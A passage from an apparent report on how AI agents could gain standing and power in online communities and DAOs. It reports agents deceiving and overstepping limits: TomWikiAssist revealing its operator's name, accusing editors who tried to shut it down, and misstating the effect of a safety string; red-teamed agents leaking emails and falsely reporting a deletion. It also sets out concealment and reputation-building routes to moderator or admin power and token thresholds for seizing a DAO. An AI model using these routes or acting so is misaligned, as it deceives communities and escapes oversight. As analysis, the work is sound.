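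An agent that wanted votes would do better to argue its case at length than to drop hints for weeks. Its advantage might be smaller in a real community, where other members can answer its claims, than in these one-to-one conversations with paid participants. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This decline would matter little in an election that lasts a week, but a moderator needs support for longer.

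Their fourth experiment comes closer to a decision with consequences, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. A member who votes for an administrator has more than £1 at stake and cannot always reverse the decision.

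### How agents change a group's shared language

An agent can also influence a group without arguing for anything. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, members were paired at random. Each wrote a description, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Groups in such games tend to settle on a common description. The researchers varied the share of agents and measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 means identical in meaning.

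| Share of agents | People in the group | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

When agents made up 12.5% of the group, the three agents tended to move towards the people's wording, although three are too few to be sure. When agents made up a third or more, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. Members agreed with each other about equally well in the groups with the fewest and the most agents, but the group with the fewest used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with the most used "triangle" and "square". People in the group that was three-quarters agents reported less agreement with the description their group had settled on.

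Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' similarity to one another. All the agents ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions and then changed them less than people did. People kept seeing the same wording from different partners and gradually adopted it, even though, other things being equal, they were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale to adopt wording from a partner they took for an AI.

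Of the 127 people in the experiment, 79 took part in the comparison in the table, with one group for each share of agents, and the other 48 took part in variations at the 33.3% level. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from the particular people in each group, and the result at 75% depends on only six people. A related experiment also found less mutual adjustment between people and agents. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people described shapes for 50 rounds with a single partner, either a person or GPT-5. Pairs of people formed conventions, as did pairs of copies of the model, but mixed pairs did not. Agents may therefore need to be numerous to change how people speak. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a dozen accounts running on one model could shift what people on a forum treat as normal without any of the accounts holding an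 office.

### The cost of being labelled an AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used only human players to isolate the effect of being labelled as AI. They had 2,234 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players had 12 points to divide, and any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players did not know which label the others saw for them.

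In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round on average and those labelled human £0.879, a gap of about 18%. The "AI" players were in fewer final agreements (83.5%, against 88.2% for the "human" players), but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements that did include them. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind also favoured the "human" in their opening offers, offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

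The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. It was also about the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person, although the test could not rule out a modest difference. The member of the AIR-L mailing list who wanted an agent's creator to introduce it made a reasonable request, but an introduction may not lead people to treat the agent better. The sample came from one online panel in the United States, and a points game leaves out everything an agent might do to win people over.

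Labelling a group member as an AI matters less when nobody can see who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three and added a simple program, labelled either human or AI, as the fourth player. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which grew by half and was shared equally among the four. Players saw only the group's total contribution. They gave about the same amount whether the program was labelled human or AI, and the analysis ruled out an average difference of more than 5 tokens. In most small institutions, people can see who did what, because a forum or a code-hosting site attaches a name to every contribution.

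### What disclosure costs and what concealment gains

An agent that discloses that it is an AI can sometimes overcome the disadvantage this creates. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people in which humans and AI bots competed to be chosen as partners. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference version covering 675 of the participants, gives the details. In each round, a person received 10 points, asked two candidates a question, and then either kept the points or invested them in one of the candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returned some share of it. The bots ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had no instructions about strategy.

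In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates. But when participants weren't told which candidates were bots, those who invested chose a human 53% of the time, statistically no different from an even split. They noticed that some candidates were generous but didn't work out which, and they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans. By the last round, they expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who were returning 9.7.

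In a second experiment, labels identifying the bots changed this. People chose the human candidate 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but 42% of the time in the last five of the ten rounds. Labeled bots therefore received fewer investments at first, but later received more than they would have without labels.

The penalty in the bargaining game lasted all ten rounds, probably because the players labelled AI were people, who behaved much like everyone else and gave others no reason to revise their opinion. An agent that discloses that it is an AI may have to behave visibly better than a human member for long enough that people notice, and even that may not be enough. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, until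 the partners learned that they were bots. People can also prefer a human even when they rate the AI as better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants in one experiment chose a human to respond to them 58.4% of the time.

In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the same three players never met twice, so during the recovery people were mostly learning about bots in general rather than about any particular bot. If members of a real community learn the same way, good work by some agents could lead them to trust another operator's agent that has done nothing to earn that trust.

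An agent that conceals what it is avoids the early penalty, and it may not even have to lie. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was making the decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. People are usually unsure online, since most agents do not disclose what they are by default. An agent that stays silent also gets past rules that would exclude it however well it behaved, such as Starship's ban on unsupervised agents.

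An agent whose work is only average gains the most from hiding that it is an AI, because its later work would not make up for the label. An unusually good agent gains less from hiding, since the hidden bots did no better than people who returned far fewer points. Either kind can lose its whole record at once if somebody identifies it as an AI, as the Zurich accounts did when Reddit banned them.

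## Becoming a moderator or administrator of an online community

Wikipedia's editors vote on who becomes an administrator, Reddit and Discord let whoever already runs a group choose its moderators, and some forum software automatically promotes accounts that have been active enough. An AI agent would need a different kind of record for each of these systems. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, because its editors discuss candidates in public and the site archives the discussions.

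### How Wikipedia chooses administrators

The only formal requirement for an administrator of the English Wikipedia is an account with 500 edits and 30 days of experience, according to Wikipedia's requests for adminship page. Candidates with little more than that usually fail. Candidates nominate themselves or accept a nomination, and other editors then discuss them for at least seven days. Each editor can ask a candidate two questions. In a close case, a vote with detailed reasons counts for more than one without. Two successful requests in February 2024 ended 265 votes to 2 and 215 to 63.

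Since October 2024, candidates have also been able to run in secret-ballot elections. Wikipedia's administrator elections page links the change to a shortage of candidates. Public requests fell from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016 and then averaged about 23 a year. Editors took this as a sign that the process had become unfriendly. In the first three elections, 26 of 60 candidates won.

| | Public request | Election |
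|---|---|---|
| When | Any time | About every five months |
| Discussion | Seven days, overlapping with the vote | Five days, before a seven-day vote |
| Ballot | Open | Secret |
| Support needed | Usually 65–75%, with bureaucrats deciding close cases | 70%, and at least 20 votes in favour |
| Check on voters | Bureaucrats can discount suspicious votes | Three trusted editors inspect voters' technical data |

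Voters in both procedures look at a candidate's editing history and answers to questions, and at the opinions of people who have worked with the candidate. An agent could supply the first two in quantity. Good opinions take longer to earn, but most editors know each other only through written messages, and neither procedure requires candidates to show who they are offline. The election software blocks votes from bots only if somebody has registered their accounts as bots. Human administrators run a few registered bots that have administrator powers for narrow jobs, such as deleting broken redirects.

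In *Taking Up the Mop* (2008), Moira Burke and Robert Kraut analysed all 1,551 requests for adminship from January 2006 to October 2007. They found that a high edit count alone did not lead to adminship, and that voters had come to put more weight on experience with policy and organisation. In 2013, researchers in Warsaw used candidates' editing histories to model votes on the Polish Wikipedia, and judged the model accurate enough to recommend candidates. The operator of an AI agent could use such a model to find out what the agent's record still lacks.

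A good record is also a limited guide to what an editor will do as an administrator. *Manipulation among the arbiters of collective intelligence* (Das et al., 2013) found that editors often turned to more controversial articles after their promotion. They may have done so because administrators have to deal with disputes, rather than because they had been hiding their interests. Either way, voters had seen less of how these editors behaved on the subjects where an administrator with an agenda could do the most harm.

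Building one convincing candidate would probably take less work than faking the voters. Suppose 300 genuine editors vote in an election and 60% of them support a candidate. It would take 100 fake supporters to raise that share to 70% (280 of 400 votes). Each fake voter needs 500 edits, so the operator has to make 50,000 edits and then get all 100 accounts past the people who check for duplicates. By comparison, an account called Eostrix had made 22,000 edits when it nearly became an administrator in 2021.

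### Eostrix

Eostrix had been on Wikipedia for almost exactly two years when it stood for adminship. The archived request, *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), records a final tally of 123 in favour, 1 against and 2 neutral (99% support). The request still failed, closing on 20 October 2021, because the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles Wikipedia's most serious disputes, had blocked the account during the request. The committee had concluded that Eostrix was a sockpuppet of Icewhiz, an editor it had banned in 2019.

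The voters had not noticed, and a committee member quoted in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) said that the attempt "probably would have" worked without one colleague, who had pursued the account for quite some time. The matter became urgent when Eostrix ran for adminship. The committee was not unanimous in its decision and published little or no evidence. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny being Eostrix, and somebody claiming to be Eostrix denied the connection on an outside discussion site. Members of that site replied that Eostrix and Icewhiz both wrote "all be it" for "albeit", a rare mistake.

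Some editors then proposed checking every candidate's technical data for signs of sockpuppets. Others objected on privacy grounds and argued that this check would not have exposed Eostrix.

In a comment under the article by Artoria2e5 and colleagues, one reader counted about 8,500 of the candidate's edits to encyclopedia articles and found that 84% were automated. The other 1,429 edits would amount to about 48 hours of work at two minutes each. Volunteers have used semi-automated editing tools for years, and there is nothing wrong with that, but 123 experienced editors supported a candidate whose work on articles had come largely from software. An AI agent could also have done the remaining 1,429 edits.

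Another commenter wondered who was being fooled if an attacker has to contribute usefully for years, only to be found out. This is the argument for requiring newcomers to do useful work before they are trusted, and it has the same weakness here as in software projects. Icewhiz spent a good deal of time on Eostrix and lost all of it when the account was blocked. An operator who loses an agent's account loses the money spent running it, and can have other agents at different stages of their two years.

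The committee could also compare Eostrix with an earlier, banned editor. A new agent may have no such predecessor and may make no spelling mistakes that carry over from one account to the next.

### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist was the Wikipedia account of an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude model and the OpenClaw software. The agent's blog, *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), describes it as a personal assistant that helps a man named Bryan with tasks, research and scheduling. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology firm Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), Jacobs said he let the agent loose on Wikipedia because "a bunch of important stuff" was missing and he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it.

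The account began editing on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March 2026. The agent said it wrote articles on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review, but volunteers who check new articles flagged it as AI-written on 6 March, less than a week after the account's first edits. The agent later wrote that it had been editing "for weeks", but IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) also dates its first edits to the first week of March. The agent described its editing as "at scale", whereas The Wikipedian thought it had kept to the pace and volume of a human editor.

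Once flagged, the agent quickly admitted that it was an AI. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources. It had not applied for the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude models, and the agent stopped replying. An administrator called Chaotic Enby then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

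Blocked editors can usually still write on their own talk page, where others leave them messages. Within a week Chaotic Enby went back to the agent's talk page to ask what the account had been for and whether Bryan had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered that Bryan had set a general direction, but it had picked the articles and he had not reviewed its edits before they went live. It also gave his full name. The Wikipedian reports that nobody had asked for the name, but in *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) the agent describes several editors asking who ran it. Either way, the disclosure created a problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another person's identity and its rules do not cover an agent that reveals its operator's.

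An editor posted the string again, and this time the agent kept writing. On its talk page, it accused the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassment for trying to shut it down. It also argued that asking for its operator's identity was an attack on a private person. The block kept it from posting its complaint on the noticeboard for such cases, so it asked any uninvolved editor to post it. An administrator instead removed its access to the talk page.

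The agent published *The Interrogation* on 12 March. In it, the agent accepts the block as fair and objects to the questioning that followed, but does not mention the complaint it had made. It also argues that Wikipedia's policies assume a person can answer for an account, and that an agent with a general instruction from its operator fits neither the rules for people nor the rules for bots. In a separate post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it warned other agents about the string.

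Jacobs may have influenced what looks like the agent's defense of its place in the community. Gizmodo reports that he admitted he "might have suggested" that it write about Wikipedia. He also called the ban an overreaction and objected to the attempts to find out who was behind the agent, so its posts expressed complaints that he shared. The agent wrote that the string did not affect it, although it had gone silent the first time. The editor it had accused searched its public code history and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent seems to have chosen its own subjects, but the main evidence for this is what it told the editors. Nobody has shown whether Jacobs also suggested the complaint on the talk page.

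TomWikiAssist was never close to becoming an administrator, since it was blocked long before the 30 days a candidate needs. But it did show some of the policy knowledge that Burke and Kraut found voters look for. It matched each grievance to a rule and knew which noticeboard handled conduct complaints, which a human newcomer might need months to learn. Editors were unmoved because they knew an AI was complaining about the people who had caught it.

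Other agents disclosed less. On 19 March, editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind, which they suspected was an agent. It was making AI-written edits to various articles, ignoring warnings, and connecting through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It stopped when challenged, and an administrator blocked it.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported that agents belonging to OpenAI had tried to edit pages without disclosure or approval. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, writes that some of the edits were meant to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, wrote about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, although the foundation saw no sign that this led to coordination. These agents were using Wikipedia as a tool for other tasks and had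 no obvious use for a good reputation there, so the foundation's findings are poor evidence that agents seek standing among editors.

### What the March 2026 guideline covers

Wikipedia editors had been debating AI agents since mid-February, in a discussion that drew more than 140 comments. On 20 March 2026, two weeks after volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist, they adopted a stricter guideline. The old one only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), the new one also prohibits AI-generated text in existing articles. Editors can still use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help translate articles into English.

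Quartz reports the vote as 40 to 2, but a figure of 44 to 2 has also circulated. Adair mentions overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, which fits both. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, gives no count. The difference has no practical effect, because Wikipedia decides such questions by consensus and does not require a fixed majority.

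Chaotic Enby, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, also proposed the guideline, with help from a group of volunteers who clean up AI-written text. Bluerasberry and colleagues recount that Chaotic Enby had thought an earlier guideline was unlikely to last because editors were divided over AI, but then saw cautious optimism turning into "genuine worry".

The guideline is about the text of articles, but much of the work that leads to adminship is of other kinds, such as reverting vandalism, sorting pages into categories and commenting on policy. An agent that does this work without approval still breaks the rules on bots, but editors can't enforce those rules until they recognise it as an agent. Under the guideline, reviewers should also not act on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. This protects human editors from false accusations, and it also gives a careful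 agent some protection.

### Automatic promotion

Discourse, a widely used forum program, can give members more power without anyone deciding to. It assigns each account a trust level based on its activity. By default, an account becomes a "regular" only if it has visited on at least half of the past 100 days, read a good share of the new posts, replied in at least ten discussions and received at least 20 likes, among other conditions. Regulars can rename other people's discussions and move them to another category. If a regular reports a brand-new account's post as spam, the software hides the post at once. Only staff can promote an account to the highest level, "leader". Leaders can edit any post and close any discussion.

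Most of these conditions measure attendance, and an agent can visit every day and open every post. The likes have to come from other members, but a few helpful answers a week should earn enough of them. The visit requirement means that no account can qualify in less than 50 days, but an operator can wait out that period on many forums at once, as in software projects.

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, relies more on other people's judgement. Each upvote on an answer earns its writer 10 points, and points unlock powers. On its established sites, members have traditionally needed 3,000 points to vote on closing a question and 10,000 to vote on deleting one. An agent that earned points only from upvotes on its answers would need 300 of them before it could vote to close a question. Even then, it usually could not close one alone, because closing takes several members'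 votes. Full moderators have to win an election. Stack Overflow, the network's largest site, banned AI-written answers in December 2022, so an agent there would have to hide how it earned its points.

A trust level measures activity, so an automatic system cannot distinguish a devoted member from a persistent program unless somebody adds a rule about programs. Discourse has added one on its own forum, banning agents that act as if they were real users. The company objects to agents acting for supposed users "without an admin in the loop", but it is more open to AI tools that help a forum's administrators. Other forums that use its software set their own rules.

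### Appointment on Reddit and Discord

On Reddit, the person who creates a community becomes its first moderator and invites the others, and ordinary members have no vote. Moderators who need help often ask applicants about their experience, their time zone and how many hours they can give. An agent can offer to moderate at any hour, which few volunteers can, and can fill in an application as well as most people. On Discord, a chat service where each group has its own server, the owner creates roles with powers such as deleting messages or banning members, and assigns them to accounts. Bots have an official type of account and can hold the same roles. On either service, an agent needs the approval of only one or two people, one of whom may be its operator.

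404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee* reports on a Discord server for gay gamers whose moderators included Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. After the company's Claude chatbot launched on the server, members voted to restrict it to its own channel, but Clinton overrode them. Members who spoke anonymously said the once lively server had become a ghost town, and they blamed the chatbot and Clinton's behaviour after its launch.

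This account comes mainly from people who were unhappy with the decision, and the dispute was about where the chatbot could talk, not whether it could ban or punish members. But the chatbot did not need members' support to stay, because a human with authority wanted it there. Members could object or leave, and many apparently left. An agent running for election in the same group would almost certainly have lost.

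Reddit can also give AI more power without consulting a community's members. Moderators can still leave Rules Hub, its language-model tool, switched off, but Reddit wants it to replace the older filter, Automod. Ray and Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quote one moderator who found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules and who called Automod "load bearing". A Reddit vice-president conceded that the new tool was "not even close" to replacing the old one, but said Reddit still aimed to move communities to it. If Reddit eventually withdraws Automod, moderators who need automatic enforcement will have to accept a model's interpretation of their rules. The model would then have more control over what members can post, even though it has no record of contributions and nobody voted for it.

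Reddit also wants to rely less on account age and karma, a score based on the votes that a user's posts and comments receive. Many communities automatically remove posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, which drives away genuine newcomers. Ray and Scott point out that these thresholds also hold back spammers and banned users who open new accounts. An operator who starts many agents at once would also benefit from lower thresholds, unless Reddit's AI can tell those agents from real newcomers.

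### Whom an appointed agent obeys

A person who appoints an agent as moderator expects it to follow their instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents do this when other people can also talk to them. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and change files, including its own operating instructions. The agents also had email accounts and talked to people on Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

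The study calls each agent's operator its owner. Researchers asked agents they did not own to list and transfer files, run commands and hand over emails. The agents complied with most of these requests, even when a request had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner. In one case, a researcher complained to an agent about a lost message, blamed it for a breach of privacy and said time was short. The agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine.

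The agents did refuse some requests, usually ones that looked obviously suspicious. One refused to give a researcher a social security number, but forwarded the whole email containing it when the researcher asked for the email instead. Another refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. A third agreed to keep a stranger's secret and, after the stranger had twice approved the step, disabled its own email program to protect it. The owner had to set up the program again, and the secret was still in the mailbox, although the agent had reported deleting it.

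Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate how often agents fail. They also did not follow OpenClaw's advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent through services such as Discord. A more careful owner could have prevented some of these failures.

That precaution is hard to apply to a moderator, because an agent that ignored everyone except its owner could not take members' reports and appeals. An agent that listened to members would have to judge which requests deserved action, and the agents in this study often judged by whether a request sounded harmless. A member who wanted a rival banned could present the request as an urgent but ordinary report and get the agent to use powers that the member did not have.

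## How voting power becomes control of a DAO

An AI agent needs someone's approval to become a moderator or an administrator, but it may gain control of a DAO without anyone's approval if it has enough votes. The number it needs depends on how many tokens other holders vote with and how those votes split. The fund at stake can be large. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) put the fund of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, at $4 billion.

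### From a forum post to automatic execution

*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for proposing a change to Uniswap or to Compound, the lending service. Someone posts an idea on the forum, members discuss it, and there may be an informal poll. The author then drops the idea or submits it for a formal vote, which requires a minimum number of tokens.

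At Compound, a proposal waits three days for review, voting lasts three days, and a successful proposal waits another two days, according to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023). To pass, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes, which is 4% of Compound's 10 million tokens. The blockchain then runs the proposal's code, including any mistakes in it. A payment can therefore go from submission to execution in eight days without any officer approving it. In September 2021, Compound's voters passed proposal 62, which contained a bug that let users claim too many tokens, and the DAO lost about $50 million worth.

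DAOs that vote on an outside website usually need people to carry out the result. At Balancer, another exchange, six of eleven trusted administrators must sign a decision before it takes effect. At Convex Finance, an investment service, the administrators can refuse a proposal they consider harmful even if it won the vote, so an agent with a majority would still need their cooperation.

Holding tokens is the simplest way for an agent to take part. Voting on the blockchain carries a fee. Messias and colleagues found that this fee averaged $7.88 and ranged from 3 cents to $294. It deters small holders much more than large ones.

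Token holders can also delegate their votes to an agent. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) found that a few highly ranked delegates gather a large share of the votes whether or not their views match the community's. An agent that votes on everything and publishes its reasons should do well in any ranking based on activity.

Writing proposals is a less obvious source of influence. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals from 2020 to 2023. Options that the proposer voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than other options. About a third of that gap came from the proposer's own votes. Proposers probably also avoid proposals that they expect to lose, so the gap overstates how far they sway other voters. But they decide what is voted on.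 Alameda Research, a trading firm, submitted three proposals to Compound, and one that passed let people borrow against a kind of token in which Alameda had a large business.

Finally, an agent can advise voters. According to Shreves's *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, the company x23.ai supplied AI summaries and other information for 29 DAOs before it closed in September 2025. If most voters read only the summary, the agent that writes it could affect the result without owning any tokens, and the blockchain would not record its influence.

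### How many tokens an attacker needs

Holders use only a small share of a DAO's tokens to vote. *Slaying the Dragon*, by Balietti and colleagues, cites research that found average turnout below 10% of tokens at Uniswap and Compound. The numbers of voters and proposals in major DAOs both fell in 2025, according to DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025*.

Shreves repeats a common estimate that if 15% of all tokens vote, an attacker needs about 7.65% of the supply (51% of 15%) to control the outcome. This assumes that the attacker's tokens are part of the 15%, bought from people who would otherwise have voted, which leaves 7.35% to vote against the attacker.

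An attacker is more likely to find tokens that nobody votes with. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined 48 large DAOs, 36 of which require holders to register before voting. On average, holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens. In 14 of the 36, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than holders had registered. These tokens are the easiest to buy or borrow, and an attacker who votes with them adds to the turnout.

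Let t be the share of all tokens that would vote anyway, s the fraction of those votes that support the attacker's proposal, and a the share of tokens that the attacker adds. The proposal gets a + st in favour and (1 − s)t against, so it passes if

a > t(1 − 2s).

With t = 15%, the result depends heavily on s:

| How the existing 15% votes | Tokens the attacker must add |
|---|---|
| All against | More than 15% |
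| Three-quarters against | More than 7.5% |
| 60% against | More than 3% |
| Evenly split | Any amount |

Adding the quoted 7.65% is enough only if roughly a quarter of the existing voters already support the proposal. The attacker needs about twice as much if all of them oppose it, and only one token if they are evenly split.

An attacker could also buy only some of their tokens from active voters. If a fraction f of the attacker's tokens comes from active voters, and everyone else who votes opposes the proposal, the attacker needs more than t/(1 + f). This threshold is 15% when f is 0, 10% when f is one half and 7.5% when f is 1. The quoted figure is slightly higher than 7.5% because it uses 51% rather than a bare majority.

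The proposal must also reach the quorum, which can be low. *Comparing Quorum Requirements across DAOs* puts Arbitrum's quorum for ordinary proposals at 145 million tokens, about 1.4% of the supply. An attacker with that many tokens can pass a proposal if nobody else votes. Where votes against count towards the quorum, opponents can help the attacker by voting. Suppose the quorum is 4%, the attacker has 3%, and opponents have 1.5%. The proposal fails if the opponents stay away, but if they vote, turnout reaches 4.5% and it passes by two to one. Aave, a lending service, avoids this problem by counting only votes in favour towards the quorum, and Arbitrum counts only those and abstentions.

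Turnout can also rise once people see a threat. A proposal that would have taken money from Indexed Finance's treasury nearly passed because too few members were voting, but one member raised the alarm and many others voted against it at the last minute. An attacker therefore benefits if a proposal looks so dull that members don't read it.

### Why a small share can decide a vote

An account's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can change a result. It counts the combinations of voters that can pass a proposal but would fail to if that voter withdrew.

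Suppose delegates A, B and C have 45, 45 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 51.

| In favour | Votes | Who could defeat it by withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | Either |
| A and C | 55 | Either |
| B and C | 55 | Either |
| A, B and C | 100 | Nobody |

Each delegate is decisive in two cases, so each has a third of the power, although C has only a tenth of the votes. The mismatch can be even greater. If the votes are split 50, 49 and 1, the delegate with one vote has as much power as the delegate with 49. If they are split 51, 39 and 10, the delegate with 51 has all the power.

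The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true in practice. If A and B always agree, C never decides the outcome. But where two large holders often disagree, an agent with a modest delegation could decide many votes.

Only a few voters usually matter in a DAO. At Compound, Messias and colleagues found that it took an average of 2.84 voters to reach half of the votes cast. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that the largest voter in its sample cast 46% of the votes on average, and it cites earlier work in which two voters could decide the result in many DAOs. Pahari and colleagues found that the top ten voters held more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs they studied.

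A delegation from one large holder could therefore make an agent one of the three or so voters who decide most proposals, so it would not need thousands of supporters. AI did best in persuasion experiments that used long one-to-one conversations. That format would suit an attempt to win over a single large holder, although someone with millions at stake may be harder to persuade than a paid study participant.

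### Takeovers by people

People have already taken over DAOs in several ways, and there is no sign that an AI agent was involved in any of the four cases here.

The takeover of Build Finance in February 2022 was the simplest. The attacker only had to outvote the few members who took part. The attacker then created more than a million new tokens and sold them.

An attacker needed a majority of votes for only a few seconds to steal from Beanstalk, which ran a digital currency. In April 2022, the attacker submitted a harmful proposal, waited a day, and borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to execute the proposal immediately under an emergency rule. The attacker then repaid the loans in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost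 $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

In May 2023, an attacker took control of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, without buying a majority of the votes. The attacker submitted a proposal and said it worked like one that members had already approved. Members passed it, but the proposal's code had an extra function that let the attacker delete that code and put different code at the same address. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate votes. The attacker withdrew several hundred thousand tokens, then submitted a second proposal that returned control to the members, who accepted it.

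In July 2024, Humpy proposed that Compound pay out 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. About 13% of all tokens voted, close to the 15% in the example above, and 6.8% in favor was enough to win. Opponents had noticed the danger but still lost by less than 0.5% of all tokens. Humpy dropped the proposal before the payment was made, in exchange for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

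Buying tokens is a common way to gain control of a DAO. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in which 10 attackers bought tokens on the open market and could vote with them immediately. An agent could make such purchases easier to plan by watching hundreds of DAOs and comparing the price of a majority with the size of each DAO's fund, which is tedious work for a person. But it would still need the money, and in most of these cases money or a loophole mattered more than the ability to follow many votes.

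### An AI voter that usually agrees with the result

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on past DAO proposals. For each proposal, four programs gathered the text and votes, the forum discussion, changes in the tally over time, and market data. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, then had to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth and explain why. The votes were simulated, so the model had no real power.

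The researchers checked whether the model's choice matched the final result. They also calculated what share of the voting power, and what share of the individual voters, had chosen the same option. The model matched the result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human who had voted at least five times. The figures differ greatly by type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Number | Humans matched the result | AI matched the result |
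|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, proposes a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, proposes no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, proposes a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, proposes no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Most of these votes were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, and in the largest group, a program that approved every proposed change would probably have done almost as well as the model. On 156 contested votes, where the winner had at most 60% of the voting power, the model matched the result only 54% of the time.

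Copying the running tally, which the model could see, explains little of its overall score. The model still matched the result 91.7% of the time when it had only the information available at the opening of a vote, and the later information changed its choice on only 134 proposals.

The larger problem is that a majority can be wrong. A voter who correctly opposes a bad proposal loses points under this measure, and a vote for the proposal that handed over control of Build Finance would have counted as a success. Where three wallets decide most votes, matching the result may mean little more than agreeing with those wallets. On the contested votes, the model agreed with 67% of the individual voters but only 45% of the voting power. It therefore tended to side with the more numerous small holders, which could be a strength even though it lowers the score.

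Capponi and colleagues also looked at how token prices moved afterwards. In three of the four groups in the table, prices rose after 46% to 52% of the options the model chose, compared with 46% to 48% of the options that won. Both ranges are close to chance, and they mostly cover the same decisions because the model nearly always agreed with the result. In the smallest group, where the model disagreed with the result most often, prices rose after 32% of its choices and 47% of the winning ones, but 71 proposals are too few to support a firm conclusion. A more useful test of judgement would mix known malicious proposals, such as the one at Tornado Cash, with ordinary ones and check which the model rejected.

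### AI delegates for ENS, and NEAR's plans

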